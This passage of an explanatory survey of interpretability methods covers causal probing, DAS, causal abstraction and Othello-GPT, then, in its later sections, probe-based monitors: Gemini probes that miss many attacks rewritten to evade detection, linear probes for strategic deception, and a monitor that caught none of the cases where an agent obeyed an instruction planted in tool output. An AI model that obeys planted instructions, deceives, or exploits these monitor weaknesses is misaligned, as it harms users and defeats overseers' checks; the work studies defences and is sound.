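3. She rotates both activations with an orthogonal matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
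4. She adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, over many pairs, to bring the network's outputs closer to the causal model's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If $U$ is the matrix formed by the first $k$ rows of $R$, the swap is

$$\tilde h = h + U^\top U (s - h).$$

With $k = 1$ and $U = w^\top$, this is the interchange formula from the worked example.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that correctly computes "p and q" for all inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The base input $(0, 1)$ gives hidden values of $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source input $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. If the first hidden neuron represented p, copying its value from the source into the base would make both p and q true, and the output should change to "true". But the hidden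 values after the swap add up to $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still outputs "false". If the hidden values are first rotated back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are p and q, and swapping the first one works every time. A researcher who swapped only whole neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of p.

They also tried DAS on trained networks. One network received two pairs of items and had to answer "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they matched in only one. DAS found a subspace for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal", and swapping their values between inputs had the predicted effect in 100% of tests. The second task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another that differed in a single word. DAS again reached 100%, this time with a variable for whether one word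 entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that subspace could be split into separate representations of the two words, so despite the perfect score, it didn't encode the relation between them. The equality network's subspaces couldn't be split this way.

Later versions of DAS give the search more freedom. In the original, the researcher chooses $k$, the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns $k$ and applies it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible function in place of the rotation and sets aside an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. This freedom also makes it easier for the search to find a subspace that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

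### Causal abstraction

DAS rests on a general theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the simple model $\mathcal{H}$, and let the alignment map $\tau$ translate states of the network into values of the simple model's variables. Geiger and colleagues count $\mathcal{H}$ as an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to a value $i$,

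$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

On the left, the researcher edits the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the input and the edit first, then runs the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result. In the agreement example, moving the activation to the singular side and reading off the network's verb must give the same answer as setting "number" to singular in the simple model.

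In the standard theory, an intervention replaces a variable completely. The swap from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.2, -1.4)$ doesn't fit this definition, because it changes both coordinates but each still depends partly on "cabinet". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases with a broader kind of intervention, which turns the rule that normally determines a variable into a new rule. The paper shows that erasure, steering, activation swaps and DAS all fit into this framework.

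The framework is meant to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. It makes a proposed explanation easier to refute, because a researcher has to write down the simple model and the alignment map, and one edit with the wrong result is then a counterexample. Researchers can also measure and change every number in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

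### Interchange accuracy and controls

Exact abstraction is rare in practice, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that come out as the simple model predicts. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_j$ and a source $s_j$, interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{simple model's output after the swap}\big],$$

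where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. That holds only if the researcher has tried them all, and normally she tries a sample.

The score also depends on which pairs she samples. If the base and source subjects have the same number in half of the pairs, the right result for those pairs is no change. An intervention that did nothing would then score about 50%, provided the network usually gets the verb right.

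Erasure can remove hundreds of directions, which might hurt any model regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. Removing the 264 directions for parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing 264 random ones cut it only to 90%. The control can also show that an experiment has failed. When BERT had to predict hidden words, INLP needed so many rounds to erase grammatical relations that nothing was left of the activations. Accuracy fell from 57% to 4.67% with both INLP and the random control, so the result provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

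Their other control tests whether the erasure removed too much. They gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained the last step of the computation to use them. If the labels restore the model's accuracy, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. For grammatical relations on visible words, it recovered only to 74%, from an original 94%, so the erasure had probably destroyed other information as well.

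Ravfogel and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AlterRep by repeating their edits in ten random subspaces. In the full-sized BERT, error rates sometimes moved slightly, but not in the pattern that grammar predicts. In smaller versions of BERT, random edits had larger effects. A change that follows the predicted pattern is therefore better evidence than a change alone.

### Completeness and selectivity

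A random control doesn't show whether the edit did what the experimenter intended. The activation may still encode a plural after she tries to make it singular, or she may also have changed what it encodes about the nearer noun. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems with validation probes, which they train on separate data and never use to make the edits.

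Completeness measures how close the validation probe's answer comes to the intended one. Let $\hat P$ be the probabilities that the probe gives after the edit, $P^*$ the intended probabilities, and $d$ the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For an edit that replaces one value with another,

$$C = 1 - d(\hat P, P^*).$$

If the experimenter wants "singular" and the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the intended answer is complete uncertainty, which means equal probabilities for all $k$ values of the property. The distance can then never reach 1, so they rescale it:

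$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(\hat P, P^*).$$

If the probe still leans 0.7 to 0.3 towards "plural" after erasure, the distance from 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.2, and completeness is 0.6.

Selectivity compares a probe for some other property before and after the edit:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m},$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible from the starting point. Suppose that a probe for the nearer noun goes from 0.8 singular to 0.6. The distance is 0.2, $m$ is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into one for reliability, the harmonic mean

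$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.75 give a reliability of 0.82. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to zero, so its reliability is too.

They compared six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. The target was the subject's number. The property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb, as in "the boy with the keys". Three of the methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) follow a probe's gradient, as Tucker and colleagues did, but limit how far each coordinate can move. RLACE is an erasure method that looks for the smallest subspace to remove. In the last layer, the best settings of each method gave these scores:

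| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replaces the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replaces the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

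No method did well on both measures throughout the network. Stronger settings made the edits more complete but less selective, a trade-off that Davies and Khakzar (2024) also describe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12, perhaps because BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

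The gap between replacing and removing is striking because AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. An erased activation therefore corresponds to no possible input, and the validation probes were never trained on anything like it.

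The completeness score for erasure may also be too strict because it requires the validation probe to give "singular" and "plural" equal probability for every sentence. Suppose that after an erasure the probe gives a high probability to "plural" for half of the sentences and to "singular" for the rest, with no relation to the truth. The information about grammatical number is gone, but every sentence scores close to zero. INLP and RLACE are designed only to make the labels unpredictable across the whole data set, so their low scores don't show that two thirds of the information survived.

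Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. Part of its advantage over erasure is built in, because a model that has lost the subject's number can still guess the verb correctly about half the time, while a model with the wrong number will nearly always get it wrong. Still, the comparison is a good reason to replace a value rather than remove it when possible. It also weakens a common argument against causal probing, which treats the flaws of erasure as flaws of all interventions.

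### Intervening without a trained probe

AlterRep and the gradient methods depend on a probe whose boundary may not match the way the model uses the property. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this by using the model's own output scores. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), needs a pair of words that the property distinguishes. To make a plural subject singular, the experimenter raises the score $z$ of "is" relative to that of "are":

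$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \nabla_h \big(z_{\text{is}} - z_{\text{are}}\big).$$

In the worked example, "are" leads "is" by $2\,w \cdot h$, so the gradient is $-2w = (-1.2, -1.6)$. With a step size of 1, the first step takes $(2, 1)$ to the erased activation, $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the second takes it to the reflected one, $(-0.4, -2.2)$.

The experimenter subtracts the score of "are" because an edit chosen only to raise the score of "is" might raise the score of "are" even more. When Khorasani and colleagues left out the subtraction, completeness on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.74 in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

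They scored the edits with the measures of Canby and colleagues. On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in the Llama model, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for two gradient methods. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI scored 0.89 and the next best method scored 0.61. HDMI also did well on most of the other grammatical tasks, but on one set of questions about displaced words it scored 0.63 in the Llama model, while a gradient method scored 0.96.

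These scores show that HDMI changes what a number probe reads while mostly preserving the other property. They are weaker evidence that the model uses number to choose its verbs. By default, Khorasani and colleagues edit the last layer, where the model's word scores are a linear function of the activation, so the gradient is always the difference between the output weights for the two words. Their thirty steps of size 1 therefore add thirty times that vector, which must favour "is" over "are" whether or not the model represents grammatical number. The only real test is whether the validation probe classifies an activation that favours "is" as singular. Their formula also works at earlier layers, where an edit would be more informative if the experimenter chose the direction using one pair of verbs and then checked the model's choice between other words that depend on the same number.

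## The case for requiring causal tests

Interventions take more work than probes, and even good ones often change too little or too much. The argument for requiring them anyway starts from the explanations researchers want to give. Harding imagines that BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it did so because it took "waltzes" for a verb, when it is a noun. A probe might well find "verb" in the activation for that word, but it can't show that this error led to the wrong judgement.

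### Harding's three conditions

Harding takes three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property for a particular input. Harding offers these as building blocks rather than a strict definition because theories of representation differ on how to combine them.

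A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. But a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and the model's later layers may decode it differently from the probe. Harding therefore defines the tests for use and misrepresentation in terms of every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If those layers are linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. Among equally accurate probes, Harding prefers the simplest.

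To test use, the experimenter applies what Harding calls an ablate intervention. Let $g$ be a qualifying probe for the property, and let $H$ be entropy, which is highest when the probe gives every label the same probability. An edit $a$ must make every such probe less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big).$$

It must also leave other properties alone. For every qualifying probe $g_Y$ for another property $Y$,

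$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0,$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probe's probabilities have changed. If an edit that meets both requirements makes the model's output worse, the model was using the information.

The second requirement guards against the mistake in the two-coordinate model, where an edit aimed at colour also changed number. In Harding's example, an edit meant to erase number also scrambles the activation's information about the sentence's syntax.

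Taken literally, the second requirement is impossible to meet. The subject's number and the verb form that agrees with it are different properties, but they match in every grammatical sentence, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate the definitions, for instance by training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. Whether a model represents something then becomes a matter of degree. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which properties should change along with the target.

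A correct intervention tests for misrepresentation. It moves the answers of the qualifying probes towards the true label and again leaves other properties alone. If the output improves, the activation was misrepresenting the property. In the example, the experimenter shifts the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun", and BERT should then give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. An improvement is less likely to happen by accident than a drop in performance, because random damage rarely improves a model's answers.

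The definition can count a weak representation as a misrepresentation. If an activation already encodes "noun" weakly, strengthening it might improve the output, and the activation would then meet the definition even though it encoded the right label. Millière and Buckner's version of the test avoids this by first checking that the probe finds the wrong label.

Harding's test for use also assumes that a model uses information to do well. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out similar conditions but doesn't tie representation to success. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass directions reversed will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map. A model might likewise encode the subject's number correctly and then always choose the opposite verb. Erasing the number information would improve its score, so Harding's test would miss that the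 model was using it. A safer test is whether editing the encoded content changes the output as expected, even if the model's performance improves.

### Why accurate probes may find idle information

Yetman's map also carries information about which ink the printer had, but the traveller's route doesn't depend on that information. Since most things correlate with many others, a large network will almost certainly contain information that its output doesn't depend on.

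Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, adopt the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition that a real representation must have causal powers. They describe two ways a probe could succeed without finding such a representation. Suppose that a model receives the moves of a board game and a probe recovers the position of the pieces from the model's activations. The model may only be recording the moves, while the probe has learned the rules and computes the position from that record. Or the model may represent the position, but the probe relies on other information in the activations that the model doesn't use. In either case, the probe could be as accurate as one that had found what the model uses. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the way to tell whether a probe has found what the model uses is to edit what the probe relies on and see whether the model's output changes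 as expected.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give another reason to expect correlations that the model doesn't use. To predict sequences well, a model has to compress them, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with whatever generated the sequences. Finding such a variable is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the variable represents anything.

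Beckmann and Queloz use the example of a direction that Anthropic's researchers found in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The direction becomes active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text that mentions it in several languages, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this combination of sensitivity and specificity isn't enough, and that the direction must also play a causal role in how the model deals with the bridge, and the model must exploit it.

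Beckmann and Queloz find the causal role in a steering experiment. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it didn't have one. When the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the direction is a "causal lever" that the model uses.

As with other strong steering, this is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily uses the direction. A more direct test would be to suppress the direction and then ask the model to name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

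### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore needs to know the current colour of the discs to tell which moves are legal, and a list of past moves doesn't directly provide this.

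In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. They gave it no rules and no board, and its input didn't show which squares were next to each other. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

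They then tested the models on new games. The move that the random-game version rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another model without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, although it had never seen the test sequences.

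Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer of the random-game version. Probes with two layers were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer. On a network with random weights, two-layer probes were wrong about at least 25% of squares.

The comparison with random weights already answers part of Goldstein and Levinstein's worry. An untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from the moves alone should have done fairly well on that network too. This isn't conclusive, because training might make that information much easier for a probe to use.

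Li and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board. They chose one square and used gradient descent to change the activation until the probe classified that square as the colour they wanted. They made the edit at the latest move, starting at the fourth layer, and repeated it at every later layer because those layers also use earlier, unedited information about the board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, but stopped doing so after several more.

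If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, those should be the model's $N$ most likely moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move in the model's top $N$ as an error, and each legal move missing from it as another. On 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, the average number of errors per board fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which makes 0.12 equivalent to about one illegal move in every 17 boards.

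They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most informative result in the paper. If the probe had found only a record of past moves, and the edit had changed that record into a different one, it is hard to see how the model could have chosen the right moves, because no legal record leads to any of these boards. The result makes much more sense if the model computes legal moves from something like the board itself.

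Li and colleagues also tested which squares mattered by editing each one in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's preferred move fell. In the random-game version, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If the edits had simply disrupted the model, the choice of square shouldn't have mattered so much. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because experts care about more than whether a move is legal.

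### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of the linear probes that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the representation is linear when the squares are labelled differently. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

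The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that finding a legal move requires knowing which discs belong to the player to move, but not what colour they are. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on odd moves and white on even ones, so no single direction gives the colour throughout the game. A two-layer probe can recover the colour by combining who owns the disc with whose turn it is.

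With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues no longer needed gradient descent. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second edit was new because Li and colleagues had only changed disc colours. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed owner. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model seems to use that information too, but this edit worked less well.

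They also found that the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the right moves before the layer where the probes could recover the whole board. It may use a shortcut, because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Editing the board still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model can therefore depend on the board representation and also have another way to find legal moves.

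Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching these features to the board without supervision. The original result was therefore probably not a quirk of one small network. But similar features are evidence about what the models encode, and the case that a model uses the board still depends on the editing experiments.

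Othello-GPT clearly meets Harding's first two conditions. Testing the third would need a different experiment. The championship version looks suitable because it chooses an illegal move about once in 20 turns. An experimenter could look for cases in which the probe assigns a disc the wrong colour, correct the model's representation, and see whether the model then chooses a legal move. The existing edits also resemble what URM requires, because the changed representation leads to the right conclusions about the changed board, although the experimenters made the change. But Othello-GPT has only one task, so experiments on it can't show whether an edit carries over to other tasks, as manipulable structure requires. Goldstein and Levinstein also say that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, in that they permit some moves and forbid others. They doubt that success at the game shows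 that language models can represent physical causes and effects.

### Which claims need causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the argument into a general rule for interpretability. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Their example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests:

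| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here. |
| Intervention | Does editing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal in the conditions tested. | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the edit will work against new attacks. |
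| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, which edit would have made it refuse? | This edit would have caused a refusal on this prompt. | The same edit would work on other prompts. |

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next, and evidence for counterfactual claims is especially hard to get. For instance, suppose an early layer detects mentions of weapons, and this shifts a later activation and separately causes the model to refuse. The later activation will predict refusal very well, but editing it won't change whether the model refuses. An intervention can distinguish this from a case where the later activation causes the refusal, but a probe can't.

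Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often break this rule, and that doing so causes practical problems. They cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Researchers can also break the rule by claiming too much from an intervention. Joshi and colleagues cite another case in which removing a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the result didn't generalize to different kinds of input.

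Their other main point is that evidence usually fits several explanations. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, what a researcher can learn about a model depends on which experiments she tries.

An intervention can establish that a model uses some information and still leave open how the model encodes it. Othello-GPT illustrates this, although Joshi and colleagues don't use it for this purpose. Li and colleagues' edits, based on a nonlinear probe for colour, left 0.12 errors per board. Nanda and colleagues' edits, based on a linear probe for ownership, left 0.10. Both sets of edits worked, so the success of the first could not show that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues found the simpler description by changing the labels from colour to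 ownership.

The argument for requiring causal tests is very strong when a researcher claims that a model relies on some information, or that the information explains an output. These claims need causal evidence, and a better probe would not change that.

But some claims in interpretability aren't about whether the model uses a representation. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer needs only evidence of association, so an intervention would add nothing. They also discuss pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable success at a practical task rather than by whether they explain the model. They argue that causal inference can help its supporters work out when a method that succeeds in testing will keep working elsewhere.

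Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "represents". By Harding's definition, an activation represents something only if the model uses the information it carries. Joshi and colleagues likewise deny that decodability alone shows that a model represents refusal. Harding notes that many machine learning researchers call any internal activation a representation. A researcher who uses the word that way can correctly report a probe result as a finding about representations, as long as she doesn't use it to explain the model's behaviour.

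## The case for treating decoding as enough

Some questions about a model's activations, most clearly those about privacy, are not about how the model produces its output. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from the speech model wav2vec2, and it could tell speakers apart with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer. Anyone who stores such activations should treat them as personal data. Even if the model worked as well with the speaker's identity erased, a thief could still use the unerased activations to identify people.

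Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept probing on its own for privacy audits of this kind, for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property, and for a first look before further tests. They don't accept it as evidence that the model uses the information or as a way to evaluate a model's safety.

A detector needs a correlation that will hold where people use it, but it doesn't need to meet Harding's condition that the model use the information. Similarly, a barometer can forecast rain even though moving its needle won't change the weather.

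### Detecting attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind has applied this idea to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second language model could read every prompt instead, but that might double the cost of running the system. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

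The simplest design averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j.$$

Averaging scores across tokens fails on long prompts. If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and each of those tokens scores 10 points above the rest, the average rises by only about 0.001. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so a short attack stands out however much text surrounds it. They trained the probe only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

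They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

| | Simple average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
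| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The error was lowest when the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini.

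This work does not depend on whether Gemini uses the information the probes detect. The probes are far from secure, since the selected one missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, but even Flash, which reads the text itself, missed 21%.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

Researchers have also built probes to detect when a model is being deceptive. The best-known work is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, fitting a linear classifier to the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. They trained another on short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth. Either probe adds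 only one dot product per token to the computation needed to run the model.

Researchers usually report the performance of such probes as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites an AUROC above 0.998 from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

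However, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent that had just read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output would carry it out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. The 38 cases were also just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

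Part of the difficulty was that the agent tried each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. If each of $n$ safe attempts has an independent probability $p$ of setting off the alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$ this is 40%. Gao also calculates how many safe cases an operator needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ safe cases. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all $m$ scores fall below the top 5% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^m$. Keeping that probability below 5% requires at least 59 cases.

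Gao's other monitors did better. In two settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text detected 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting. So a detector should be judged by the share of positive cases it misses at a practical threshold, tested on cases like those it will be used on.

### Checks on what a probe has found

A claim that a model encodes a property needs different checks, because an accurate probe may have done the work itself. Hewitt and Liang use their random labels as a control task and score the probe by the difference:

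$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of an intervention, is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Suppose a large probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a linear probe gets 94% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points and the linear probe's is 24, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about the activations. Barez and colleagues also recommend a measure from Voita and Titov, which counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors. By this measure, a property is more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

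Limits on a probe's capacity matter much less when the probe is used as a detector. Kramár and colleagues' best probes are nonlinear, and it makes no difference to Google whether Gemini or the probe does most of the computation needed to recognise an attack, provided the probe stays accurate on new prompts.

Even a selective probe may succeed by detecting another property that correlates with the target. Many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting the word itself. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a property shapes the activations. In wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues could decode speech sounds with 70.3% accuracy and speakers with 94.5%, but this doesn't show that speakers matter more to the representation.

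They address both problems by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe takes a list of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its grammatical role, and predicts the activation from them by linear regression. Its error is the share of variance it leaves unexplained:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2.$$

They then remove one set of features, refit the probe and see how much $UV$ rises. If removing grammatical roles makes the prediction worse even though the probe still has the words, grammar contributes something that the words don't.

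The two-coordinate model of colour and number shows how this differs from decoding. If colour takes the values $\pm 0.1$ instead of $\pm 1$, and the two properties vary independently, a probe can still decode both perfectly. But colour accounts for only $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%, of the variance, so removing it raises the encoding probe's error by 0.01, while removing number raises it by 0.99.

In BERT and several versions of wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues found that grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently, while the effect of the speaker varied a great deal with what the model had been trained to do. As they acknowledge, an encoding probe is still observational. A later layer could multiply the small colour coordinate by a hundred, and colour would then strongly affect the output despite accounting for 1% of the variance.

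### Was the information already in the input?

A probe can also pass all these tests on a property that the model did nothing to work out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a condition to exclude this from claims that a network has a "world model". Let $W$ be the world, let $\alpha$ be the process that turns it into input data, and let $f_1$ be the layers that turn the data into activations. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there is a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

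$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(W))\big) = \varphi(W),$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple or humanly understandable description of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ is the living room, $\alpha$ is the camera, and $\varphi(W)$ is the robot's position on a floor plan.

They call the world model learned only if no equally simple function $h$ gives the same result directly from the input $x$:

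$$\text{there is no simple } h \text{ such that } h(x) = g(f_1(x)).$$

Tables of how often words occur near each other already contain rough linear maps of social and geographical facts. If a network received such tables as input, finding geography in its activations with a linear probe wouldn't show that the network had learned geography.

Their definition doesn't require the network to behave well or use the world model, and they treat causal use as a separate condition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they wouldn't say that it had a model of the game.

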